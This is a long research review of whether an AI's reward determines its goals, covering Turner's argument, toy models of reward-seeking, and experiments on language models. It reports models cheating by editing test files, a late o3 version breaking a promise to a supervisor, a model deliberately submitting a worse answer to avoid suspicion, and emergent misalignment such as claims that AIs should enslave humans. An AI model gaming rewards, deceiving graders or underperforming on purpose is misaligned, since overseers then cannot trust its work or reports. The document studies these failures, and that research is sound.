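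Turner disputed the objection that training must favour agents that want reward because it selects agents that get a lot of it. Turner argued that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for leaving many descendants but produced people who mostly want other things.

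Paul Christiano replied that hardly anything correlates perfectly with reward. He argued that an agent that understands the world well will tend to score higher by choosing the actions it expects to earn reward than by trying to complete the task, so he expects gradient descent to favour reward-seeking over time. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, gave the example of an AI trained on human ratings, which can almost always score slightly higher by working out what the rater will like.

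Steven Byrnes replied to Christiano that an agent's first few rewarded experiences could leave it wanting the task done, wanting reward, or wanting both, and that it is hard to predict which. An agent that wanted the task done and understood its situation might avoid trying the actions that would teach it to want reward. Byrnes would have softened Turner's conclusion from "won't" to "won't necessarily". The softer conclusion is too weak to support premise 5, because a forecaster who relies on that premise needs to know that the agent will not want reward.

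### Agents that plan and agents that see their rewards

In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. This leaves out planners, which compute the reward they expect from each plan before they act. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued that such systems do aim at reward, using AlphaZero as an example. AlphaZero searches through possible moves, using a network to estimate how good each position is. The network might overvalue capturing pieces, but such errors matter less as the search gets deeper, because more of the result depends on how games actually end. Gwern noted that programs of this kind will sacrifice pieces or territory when they are ahead if that makes victory more certain, since their reward depends on winning and not on the margin.

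Turner replied that AlphaZero's search relies mostly on learned estimates, so the whole system may aim at something that correlated with reward in training, such as winning. Board games can't settle the disagreement because winning and reward always coincide in them. AlphaZero also models only the game, so its search can't include a plan to change its own score.

A commenter on *Physics of RL*, a 2026 blog post, distinguishes whether an agent plans ahead from whether it treats its grader as part of the world it can change. Suppose an agent's reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. A planner that takes the grader as fixed might force the user to exercise forever, which would be terrible even though the agent doesn't want reward itself. A planner that sees the grader as something it can change does want reward itself, and it might cause an equally unacceptable outcome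 by overwriting the reward signal and ignoring the user's health.

Gwern also argued that model-free training can produce an agent that follows reward. Suppose a left lever gives a reward of 1 and a right lever gives 0. A developer uses REINFORCE to train a network that receives no input, and it learns to pull the left lever. If the developer ends the training and then swaps the rewards, the network keeps pulling left. The developer then trains a network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, swapping the levers' rewards from time to time. After training ends and its parameters are fixed, this network can still respond to a swap. It pulls the wrong lever a few times, receives zeros, and switches to the other lever.

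If someone falsified the displayed numbers, the second network would presumably follow the false ones, because it has no other information about the levers. So a model-free training method doesn't guarantee that premise 5 holds. The premise is more likely to hold for a network like the coin agent's, which never receives information about its reward.

### Language models already know about reward

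Developers do not usually show a language model its score while it works, but the model learns about rewards, tests and graders from a great deal of text before reinforcement learning begins. It can therefore think about reward from the start, and training can strengthen those thoughts. For this reason, Turner has withdrawn his argument that reward could become an agent's main goal only if the desire for it formed early, when the agent had no concept of reward.

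Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because training data includes claims that clever AIs always try to get reward, and models may come to act out this stereotype. He also thinks a developer could easily get a language model to prioritize reward by telling it to. But he still maintains that reward is not by definition an agent's goal, and still predicts that ordinary training will not produce an agent that mainly pursues its reward signal.

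Turner distinguishes specification gaming from pursuing the reward signal, in reply to readers who thought language models had already proved him wrong by cheating on their tasks. A model that hardcodes the answers to a set of tests may want the tests to pass, to look competent, or to get the reward, and the cheating is the same in each case. Even a model that writes about getting a higher reward may be using the word loosely to mean doing well, imitating what people write about AI, or seeking reward only as a means to something else.

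Turner cites a 2024 experiment as evidence about whether models want the reward signal itself. Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tried to lead Claude gradually toward modifying its own reward function, and by Turner's count it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Developers now use much more reinforcement learning, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

Turner has also described a published result that would prove him wrong. Given a choice between getting more reward without completing the task and completing the task without getting more reward, a model would have to choose the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. It would have to acquire this preference through standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or examples of doing so. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering the reward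 function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

### Different motives, equal scores

Once a model can think about reward, the question is whether training will favour those thoughts over others. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats training as a process of selection, in which a motivation gains influence if the behaviour it produces earns reward. The example is a coding model that gets a point for every test it passes, plus a score from a reward model. At least three kinds of agent could earn the maximum:

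- A reward-seeker does whatever it thinks will score best.
- A schemer scores well so that it can later pursue some other goal, such as filling the world with paperclips.
- An agent with a mixture of narrower drives wants to pass tests in some situations and to please the reward model in others. If the drives have the right strengths, it never needs to think about reward at all.

The agent the developers intended may score lower than all of these. If one test contains a mistake, an agent that wants to write correct code will fail that test, while the others will pass it. An error in the reward therefore favors the other agents' goals over the intended one, even if the reward function is very short.

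The three kinds of agent score equally, so something other than score must determine which one training produces. Mallen and Shlegeris list several influences that favour different kinds. Simplicity may favour reward-seekers and schemers, because one general motive covers every task. Speed may favour narrower drives, because an agent can act on them without working out what the grader will reward. The counting argument, if one accepts it, favours schemers. But a schemer that only pursues reward in training may gradually lose its other aims and become a reward-seeker.

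What a model learned from text also affects what it comes to want. Many models finish training without trying some of the cheats that would have earned reward, so training changes their behaviour less. Mallen and Shlegeris add that if each update depends heavily on what the agent has already learned, their approach won't help much in predicting its motives. Brown and Young found some dependence of this kind in their mazes.

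Agents trained on more varied tasks may be more likely to come to want reward itself. An agent with narrow drives may have none that suits a new task, even though it knows what would score well. When this happens, training strengthens more general motives, such as wanting reward. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward function, one drive for each may be enough. This suggests that the number of different reward functions an agent is trained on could matter more than how simple each one is.

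Developers could look for reward-seekers with what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, a credible offer of high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker would accept, even if it knew the developers would then try to train the tendency away. An agent that mainly wanted to keep its influence would refuse, to look trustworthy. One commenter urged someone to build such a test, and guessed that a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, saved before any safety training, would be much more inclined than other models to do whatever earned reward. The commenter based this guess on what researchers had already seen the model do, not on the form of its reward function.

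### How reasoning about reward could spread

*Physics of RL* uses a small mathematical model to study when reward-seeking would take over. Suppose an agent reasons about reward in a share p of its attempts at a task. Those attempts earn s on average, and its other attempts earn ℓ. Its average reward is then

J = p s + (1 − p) ℓ

In policy gradient training, the raw score behind each option changes in proportion to the option's probability multiplied by its *advantage*, which is how far its reward exceeds the average. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a 2026 post from an AI safety research group, derives this rule. The advantage of reasoning about reward is

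s − J = (1 − p)(s − ℓ)

and multiplying by its probability gives

change in the tendency to reason about reward ∝ p(1 − p)(s − ℓ)

The factor p appears because training can strengthen this reasoning only in attempts where it occurs. The factor 1 − p appears because, once nearly every attempt includes the reasoning, those attempts earn no more than the average. If the agent reasons about reward in half of its attempts, p(1 − p) is 0.25. If it does so once in 10,000 attempts, the product is about 0.0001, and the tendency grows 2,500 times more slowly for the same difference in score. At p = 0 the tendency does not grow at all, however large the advantage would be. This is Turner's argument about thoughts that never occur. The argument is much weaker for a model that starts with even a few such thoughts, because training can then strengthen them.

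The agent also gets better at doing the task without thinking about reward. As ℓ rises toward s, the advantage of thinking about reward shrinks, and it may disappear before p has grown much. With only one environment, the outcome therefore depends on how fast p grows compared with ℓ. In the simulations, reward-seeking prevails if it begins with a clear advantage and ordinary skill improves slowly. It can also prevail without an initial advantage if the agent quickly gets better at using what it knows about the reward.

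Training in more varied environments can help reward-seeking win out over ordinary skills. Skill at one task may be of little use in another, but an agent can try to work out what the grader rewards in any of them. Suppose that whenever training strengthens this habit in one environment, a tenth of the effect carries over to each of the others. With 101 similar environments, the habit in each one gets its own update plus a tenth of the update from each of the 100 others, so it grows 11 times as fast. If ordinary skills don't carry over, they improve no faster than before. *Physics of RL* finds that reward-seeking can then win out even if it starts much rarer. The number of environments it needs rises as its starting share falls, and plotting the two on logarithmic scales gives a nearly straight line.

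These results depend on strong assumptions. Reasoning about reward must help on average, and the habit must carry over to other tasks about as well as ordinary skills do, or better. A commenter pointed out that some ordinary skills, such as arithmetic, also carry over very widely. The third assumption, which the post calls probably unrealistic, is that practice without such reasoning doesn't improve the agent's performance when it does reason about reward. So the prediction that variety favours reward-seeking is a hypothesis that still needs experimental testing.

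If two motives earn the same reward, how common each one is at the start matters most. Suppose an agent fails in 80% of its attempts, succeeds out of concern for the task in 15%, and succeeds out of a desire for reward in 5%. A success earns 1 and a failure 0, so the average reward is 0.2 and both kinds of success have an advantage (reward minus average) of 0.8. Multiplying by the probabilities gives an update of 0.12 for concern for the task and 0.04 for the desire for reward. The more common motive gets the larger update, so its lead grows. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar result for GRPO, where the good option with the highest initial probability comes to dominate if the grader is right often enough.

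Geodesic simulated three runs in which an agent began with different mixtures of a good and a bad motive. The runs looked identical throughout training, but only the one that began with more of the good motive behaved well in new conditions. When each update used only a small sample of attempts, chance in the first few steps could also determine which of two equally rewarded strategies became dominant.

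A small difference in reward can eventually outweigh an agent's initial tendencies. In another simulation, honest work earned 0.8 on average because the agent could solve only 80% of the tasks, while cheating always earned 1. If cheating was rare at first, the agent learned to work honestly, but with enough training it switched to cheating. Whether the agent cheats therefore depends on how long it has trained as well as on how often it cheated at first.

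### Opposite beliefs about the grader

To test whether real models act on their beliefs about their graders, researchers have to separate what the grader rewards from what users or developers want. They can't just state the grader's preference in a prompt, because a capable model may recognize the test and give the answer it thinks the testers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed the models' beliefs through further training. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

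They began with harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and guides according to which graders reward comprehensions and users prefer loops. They trained another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. The documents never described how an AI behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. The measure is

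gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

where R is the rate at which the copy with those beliefs uses comprehensions. A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, and one that follows users has a negative gap. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues converted the rates to log-odds, so that a rate already close to 0% or 100% would not hide a change.

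The documents need to include an opposing preference. In early trials they described only one party's wishes, and the models inferred that others shared them. For example, after a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, it inferred that the leadership must want them too.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, each of which they had trained to please a different party (users, graders or the leadership). The method identified the right party in most tests. The main exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model.

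They then applied the method to four versions of o3 saved at different points in one long reinforcement learning run. These versions had received no safety training, so they differ from a model that a company would release. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions were more inclined to side with the grader against users, leadership and European law. Their choices between the other parties changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets, and the evidence was mixed on the other two.

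The most striking results concern honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish its work without the tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
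|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it read any of the documents. The belief that the grader rewards honesty is what changed its behaviour. In one example, the late version recalled that the leadership treats broken promises as a failure, reasoned that the grader would only run the tests, and then made the promise and broke it. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report, showed the same pattern, with a small gap early in the run and a large one late in the run.

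Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained by rewarding code that passed tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. In short programming tasks, this training raised the average shift toward the grader's preferred way of building lists from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents did not mention the cheats, so gpt-oss-120b had apparently learned something broader than how to edit a test file.

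Højmark and colleagues cite further evidence that models represent their graders, from work at Anthropic on Claude Fable 5. The model's internal activity differs between environments that are easier and harder to cheat in. When researchers pushed that activity away from the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. This suggests that it was using the representation to choose its actions.

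### What the experiment leaves open

If a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change, that doesn't show why it follows the grader. It might want approval for its own sake, or only to avoid retraining and pursue some other goal later. Honestly offering the model a reward that would expose it might distinguish the two motives, because only a model that wants approval for its own sake would accept.

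The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. The invented documents might also have made the grader more convincing than the other parties. That could distort the size of the gap, but it would not easily explain why the gap grew between versions when the documents stayed the same. Højmark and colleagues considered whether later versions had learned more from the documents, and concluded that this did not account for the change.

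The results meet part of Turner's test. When the late version of o3 believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time, even though this meant giving up on the task. This resembles choosing reward over completing the task, and the model had learned its habits through reinforcement learning. But nobody showed such a strong preference across a wide range of tasks, and the experiment gave the model no reason to tamper with the reward signal, which is different from doing what the grader rewards.

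Højmark and colleagues cite a case that comes closer to that last condition. Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. This was an attempt to deceive whoever checked the work, but a single case can't show a reliable preference.

Turner's test is also stricter than premise 5 requires. His 2022 essay counted an agent as a reward optimizer if it preferred reward to completing the task, even if it did not interfere with the reward signal. Premise 5 fails if an agent does what it thinks will earn reward when this conflicts with what its designers want. The late o3 version and the cheating gpt-oss-120b did this in some of the tasks. The CoinRun agent had no way to do it, so the premise may hold for small networks trained from scratch and fail for language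 models.

### Forecasting what a reward-seeker will do

Both copies of the late o3 version had gone through the same reinforcement learning, with the same rewards. But one broke its promise in most runs while the other kept it in most runs, because they had read different documents. Even someone who knew the entire reward function could not have used it to tell the copies apart. However simple the reward is, predicting what a reward-seeker will do requires knowing what it believes about its grader. Those beliefs may be wrong and may change when the agent reads something new.

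A reward-seeker is in some ways easier to predict than other agents. Developers who know that they have one, and know what it believes, can expect it to do whatever it thinks will be graded well. Mallen and Shlegeris consider reward-seekers more controllable than schemers for this reason. A reward-seeker's behavior is hardest to predict when no grader is present. It might act as if it were still in training, in case it is, or it might have no clear aim.

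"Reward" can also mean several things to the agent. The discussion of *Physics of RL* mentions what the grader wants, what will change the model's parameters, and the number stored in a certain place in memory. These coincide in training but not elsewhere, just like the coin and the wall.

A simple reward might make reward-seeking more likely. This is an inference from the toy model, and none of the experiments above varied how simple the reward was. A model can readily guess the rule that code must pass the tests, and then look for the easiest way to satisfy it. Guessing is harder, and more often wrong, when the reward depends on the judgement of several experts with different tastes. An easily guessed rule would therefore raise s, the average score of the attempts that reason about reward, and make the habit grow faster. The effect would depend on flaws in the rule, because if honest work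 already earns full reward, s and ℓ are equal and reasoning about reward does not improve the score.

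## The same reward with different instructions and data

Højmark and colleagues showed with their invented documents that text a model reads after training can change what it does for a grader. Premise 6 is that the text a model reads before or during reward training does not change its goal. Researchers can test this by rewarding the same behaviour twice and changing only the accompanying text.

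### Permission to cheat

In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues described such a test in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to those tasks. In another version of the training, they told the model in the prompt that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated and earned reward for it, but its misbehaviour elsewhere was 75 to 90% lower, according to Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*.

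Researchers call the spread from one kind of bad behaviour to many others *emergent misalignment*. *Inoculation prompting* means adding a request or permission for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, and Anthropic has started to use it when training Claude. In MacDiarmid's experiment, the prompt included the permission both when the model produced its attempts and when the algorithm updated the model. The later tests left the permission out, so the difference in misbehaviour had to come from training.

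*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports the same pattern. Misalignment rose when a model began to cheat, but not in training runs where the model never learned to cheat. Models that cheated with permission scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never cheated. Therefore, neither reinforcement learning on coding tasks nor cheating was enough to cause the misalignment.

A defender of premise 6 could reasonably reply that the two kinds of cheating are different acts, because only one goes against what the user wants. But the reward function gives the same cheat the same score with or without permission, so someone who knew only the reward function could not have predicted which model would misbehave elsewhere.

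### The same code after a different request

Researchers first found emergent misalignment in models trained to imitate examples, with no reward involved. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw that the user had not asked for. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as claiming that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

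Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for flawed code, for instance to teach a class. Neither these models nor models trained on secure code became broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent the model perceives behind the answers matters, as well as their content.

This result is relevant to reward because fine-tuning on example answers is mathematically close to reinforcement learning. If a grader gives 1 to some outputs and 0 to the rest, the simplest policy gradient raises the probability of the outputs that scored 1, just as imitating them would. But in reinforcement learning the model produces those outputs itself, whereas GPT-4o was trained to copy answers it would rarely have written. The fine-tuning experiments can suggest what a reward would do, but confirming that requires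 experiments like MacDiarmid's.

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model, which had been pretrained to predict a huge amount of text but not trained as an assistant. It answered every question with code, so they had to put their test questions inside a programming task. This sometimes made it hard to tell a misaligned answer from ordinary insecure code. Still, the base model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate, and a copy trained on secure code did not. The link between unrequested security flaws and general malice therefore doesn't depend on assistant training and probably comes from pretraining.

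These models may not have acquired a new goal that they competently pursue. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and not goal-directed, and distinguish it from goal misgeneralization. The experiments are stronger evidence that the surrounding text changes a model's general dispositions than that it gives the model a particular aim.

### Choosing which lesson carries over

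In CoinRun, the coin and the end wall always appeared together, and the designer could not choose which one the agent learned to pursue. With a language model, the designer can sometimes make that choice by adding a sentence to the prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Ordinarily, the model learned both habits and kept them when it answered other kinds of question. Tan and colleagues then kept the training answers the same but added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt, and left it out of the tests. This model answered in English, though still often in capitals. When the added sentence was about capitals instead, the model kept the Spanish and dropped the capitals.

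They also used the method when training a model on insecure code, adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts. The model still learned to write insecure code but showed almost no misalignment elsewhere. A prompt that described the flaws in the code also worked, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention any flaws did not, so the benefit depends on what the prompt means.

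Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the technique against four bad habits: cheating on coding tasks, relying on a misleading clue in restaurant reviews, agreeing with users' wrong answers in maths, and writing toxic replies. In one experiment, the model was trained only on cheating solutions. With two of the four prompts that asked for cheating, it solved more problems correctly after training than before. Wichers and colleagues think it learned useful things from the examples, such as correct syntax, without making a habit of cheating.

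They also offer a rough mathematical explanation. Suppose we can measure how strongly a model shows some trait. Then

change in the trait without the prompt = k × (T* − Tₚ)

where T* is the level of the trait in the training data, Tₚ is the level the model already shows before training when it gets the prompt, and k is the share of the learning that carries over when the prompt is gone. Say the data has a level of 90 on a scale of 100, and the untrained model shows 10 on its own and 80 with the prompt. If k is 1, ordinary training raises the trait by 80 points, to 90. Training with the prompt raises it by only 10, to 20.

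The Rescorla–Wagner rule has the same form. A model learns little about a trait if the prompt already produces it, just as an animal learns little about a light if a tone already leads it to expect the whole meal. In a small test with 32 comparisons, Wichers and colleagues found k consistently close to 1.

The formula also explains some failures. In one case, the researchers wanted a model to learn empathy but not playfulness from answers that showed both. A prompt asking for playful answers also made the untrained model more empathetic, so training with that prompt taught it little of either. The method is sensitive to wording. In the maths task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that on a rebuilt version of this task, the method rarely led models to correct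 the user's mistake.

### Honest answers that taught cheating

In the cases so far, the training rewarded or demonstrated bad behaviour and the prompt limited the damage. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) trained a model only on honest answers, and this made it cheat more (*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*).

Azarbal and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with several tests, one of which was wrong, so that only a program with a special exception for that test could pass them all. They prompted the model to pass the tests even if it had to make such exceptions, and it made them 28% of the time. They sampled ten answers to each problem, kept only the honest ones, and checked many of the resulting 146 examples by hand. They then removed the prompt that encouraged cheating and fine-tuned the model on these honest answers. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated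 significantly more often than before fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned it on honest answers but kept the original prompt, it cheated less than before fine-tuning.

Each example included the model's written reasoning as well as its program. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. Some discussed making an exception, but the program that followed was still correct. The programs were correctly labeled "honest", but fine-tuning raises the probability of the whole text, including any discussion of cheating.

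We can see how this might increase cheating by splitting it into two steps:

P(cheats) = P(considers cheating) × P(cheats, having considered it)

Suppose a model considers cheating in 10% of its attempts and goes through with it in half of those, so it cheats 5% of the time. Training on honest answers full of thoughts about the tests might make it consider cheating in 40% of its attempts but go through with it in only 20% of those, so it would cheat 8% of the time. If it had started by considering cheating in 90% of its attempts, that share could hardly rise, and going through with it in 20% of those cases instead of half would reduce cheating from 45% to 18%.

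Results from other models are consistent with this. The same examples made GPT-4o cheat more, but they reduced cheating in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had high cheating rates to begin with. All of these models still cheated more than they did after training with the original prompt left in.

A reward that checks only the final answer could reinforce the wrong reasoning in a similar way, because a policy gradient also strengthens everything the model wrote before a rewarded answer. Turner thinks the result supports his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. One reader argued that the experiment tests whether training on a line of reasoning makes that reasoning more common, but not whether training strengthens the particular computation inside the network that produced the answer, since some other computation might be an easier way to produce the same words.

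The reasoning might not be responsible. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that a misaligned model's number sequences can make another model misaligned, even after researchers remove numbers with sinister associations such as 666. GPT-4o-mini's honest programs could carry a similar hidden signal. Azarbal and colleagues think such signals may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini but can't fully explain it, because it also appeared in other models. Training on the programs without the reasoning would help settle this, because if cheating still rose, the reasoning could not be the whole cause. The team agreed this would be a valuable test but had not run it.

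They also say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat. But any other training procedure that made a model think more about cheating might have the same effect, however accurate its grader was.

### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

An inoculated model that passes its tests may still misbehave in other settings. Dubiński and colleagues looked for such cases by adding details from the training data to the test questions. They studied three remedies: inoculation, mixing the bad examples with harmless ones, and training on harmless ones afterwards. The table shows how often their models gave misaligned answers.

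| Training | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat (GPT-4o) | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats (GPT-4o) | near 0% | 0.4% |
| Insecure code that users had asked for, to use in teaching (GPT-4.1) | near 0% | 7.1% |

In the first two rows, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as Python text. In the third, it was a remark that the user was preparing a class. For GPT-4.1, the third row also qualifies the earlier finding that a legitimate request prevents emergent misalignment. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect.

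The cues can be surprising. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues started with a data set containing 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. Models trained on this data said their name was Hitler in 31% of replies when a tester asked for that format. Inoculation with the sentence "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this in most of the models, but when the test included that sentence, the rate was close to 100%. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but produced a rate of 90% in others that differed only in their random seed.

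These experiments used fine-tuning, and there are signs that reinforcement learning leaves less misalignment. After training on another model's wrong answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when it got its inoculation prompt again. The rate was 11.6% after training on wrong answers it had written itself, which is closer to what happens in reinforcement learning. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment. But MacDiarmid's model, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, showed a similar pattern. After safety training on chat-like prompts, its misbehaviour disappeared from chat-like tests, while up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

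### Why the prompt might matter

The most common explanation starts from what the model learned in pretraining. To predict text well, a model has to take account of who is likely to be writing it. When training rewards a cheat, it strengthens whatever in the network makes the cheat likely, which could be a tendency to act like a dishonest assistant or a tendency to do what the prompt permits. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that inoculation interrupts an association between cheating and misalignment that the model acquired in pretraining.

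Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Let the model give a 1% weight to "this assistant is dishonest" and 99% to "this assistant is honest". A dishonest assistant cheats 90% of the time, and an honest one cheats 1% of the time without permission and 80% of the time with it. By Bayes' rule, a cheat without permission raises the weight on dishonesty from 1% to 48%:

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.48

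With permission, the final 0.01 becomes 0.8, and the weight stays at about 1%. Networks don't literally do this calculation during training, but an update that favours the likelier explanation would have a similar result.

Tan and colleagues showed that a prompt's meaning can come from earlier training. They first taught a model to answer in Spanish whenever its prompt was "You are Bob." They then used the same prompt while training it on answers in Spanish and capital letters. The prompt was about as effective as a direct instruction to speak Spanish at protecting the model against learning Spanish. A similar association between "Alice" and capitals worked less well, for unknown reasons.

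Another explanation, which needs no assumptions about character, is that if a prompt already makes the behaviour likely, the training error is small and the network changes little. The formula from Wichers and colleagues is based on this idea, which applies to Spanish as well as cheating. In their experiments, prompts that drew out more of a bad habit before training generally gave better protection against it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. However, none of their prompts made the untrained Qwen 2 model cheat, and several still protected it. Those prompts may have raised the probability of cheating by too little to show up in samples. If they didn't, something other than reduced error must have protected the model. A prompt that makes cheating acceptable without making it more frequent would be a good test, because it should help only if the model's interpretation of the act matters.

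A third possibility is that the model learns the bad habit in full but ties it to the training prompt, so that removing the prompt hides the habit. *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* (2026) tests this by varying the prompt's wording across examples, which makes it harder for the model to rely on one exact phrase. Good traits then carried over to the tests better, but so did the traits the prompts were meant to suppress. Part of the benefit of inoculation therefore seems to come from tying the habit to a phrase. This can't explain the whole benefit, because an irrelevant phrase should then work as well, and both teams found that irrelevant prompts did much worse.

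*Shallow Beliefs* provides a harder test of the explanation based on character. The researchers left permission out of the prompts and instead trained a model on invented documents saying that cheating is compatible with being a well-behaved assistant. The model came to express this belief, defended it under hostile questioning, and described its own cheating more favourably. Yet it still became misaligned when it learned to cheat. This is evidence against the idea that an innocent interpretation of its behaviour is all a model needs. But the belief may have been too superficial to affect training, or the interpretation may have to be in the prompt while the model learns to cheat, as the third explanation would predict.

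### What a forecaster would need to know

All three explanations contradict premise 6, because each makes the result depend on the prompt or on what the model learned earlier. The reward function can't determine the motive of a learner that already has concepts such as permission, deception and teaching, since the same rewarded act can fit several of them. The CoinRun agent received no instructions and had not been trained on text, so the premise rules out almost nothing for an agent like that. Earlier training on other goals can still affect such an agent, as it did Brown and Young's maze agents.

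Pretraining gives a language model some of its candidate motives before anyone chooses a reward. This is also why Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he once did. Developers can try to influence those candidate motives. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* describes two 6.9-billion-parameter models pretrained on data selected to encourage good behaviour. Inoculation prompting worked on them without measurable interference. Anyone predicting a model's goals would need to know about such choices too, even though they aren't part of the reward function.

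The weaker claim, in which the forecaster also knows the learner and its training, has better support. Wichers and colleagues can estimate how well a prompt will protect a model by trying it on the untrained model, which takes much less compute than a training run. But this requires access to the model and an unwanted behavior that someone has already thought to measure. The examples with Qwen 2 also show that the estimate can miss prompts that work. The cues that brought back the Hitler persona would have been even harder to predict, because one of them was an instruction not to adopt it.

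## Whether more complicated rewards make goals harder to predict

Even if nobody can infer an agent's goal from a simple reward function, a complicated one might make the goal harder still to predict. Premise 7 makes this comparison. A reward function can become complicated because the designer adds hints to speed up learning, combines several aims, or uses signals that a simpler rule would leave out. These changes may affect what the agent learns in different ways.

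### Hints that become goals

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't penalize it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned the reward on the part of the circle that headed towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

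Adding rewards to guide learning is called *reward shaping*. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) shows how it can go wrong on a short track. Every move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A forward move now gives 2 and a backward move still gives −1, so going forward and back adds up to 1. An agent that does this a thousand times collects 1,000, far more than it would get for reaching the goal.

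In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy show how small such a bonus can be. Their agent moves between three states. It starts in a waiting state with no reward. To reach the final state, which gives a large reward, it must pass through a halfway state with a penalty of 1. From the final state, it returns to the waiting state.

Suppose the final state gives a reward of 100 and each attempt to leave the waiting state succeeds with probability 1/100. A full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them spent waiting, and gives a total reward of 99. This is about 0.97 per step, the best possible result. The worst is −1 per step, from staying in the halfway state.

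Suppose the designer replaces the penalty for the halfway state with a reward of 5, as a hint that the agent is on the right track. A full round earns 105 in 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, while staying in the halfway state earns 5 per step. An agent that maximizes this reward will stay there for good. A formula in the extended version of the paper implies that any halfway reward above about 0.99, less than 1% of the reward for the final state, would have this effect.

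Developers can also introduce such hints by accident when they train a reward model on people's choices. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. A common training method assumes that people choose whatever is immediately rewarding. Suppose people instead choose by the future reward they expect, and each choice compares two single moves from the same state. Marklund et al. prove that the reward model then learns the expected future reward of each state. In the earlier example, it would score the waiting, halfway and final states at about 0, 97 and 99.

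| Reward function | Average per step for full rounds | Average per step for stopping halfway |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer wants | 0.97 | −1 |
| With a hint of 5 | 1.03 | 5 |
| Learned from people's choices | 1.92 | 97 |

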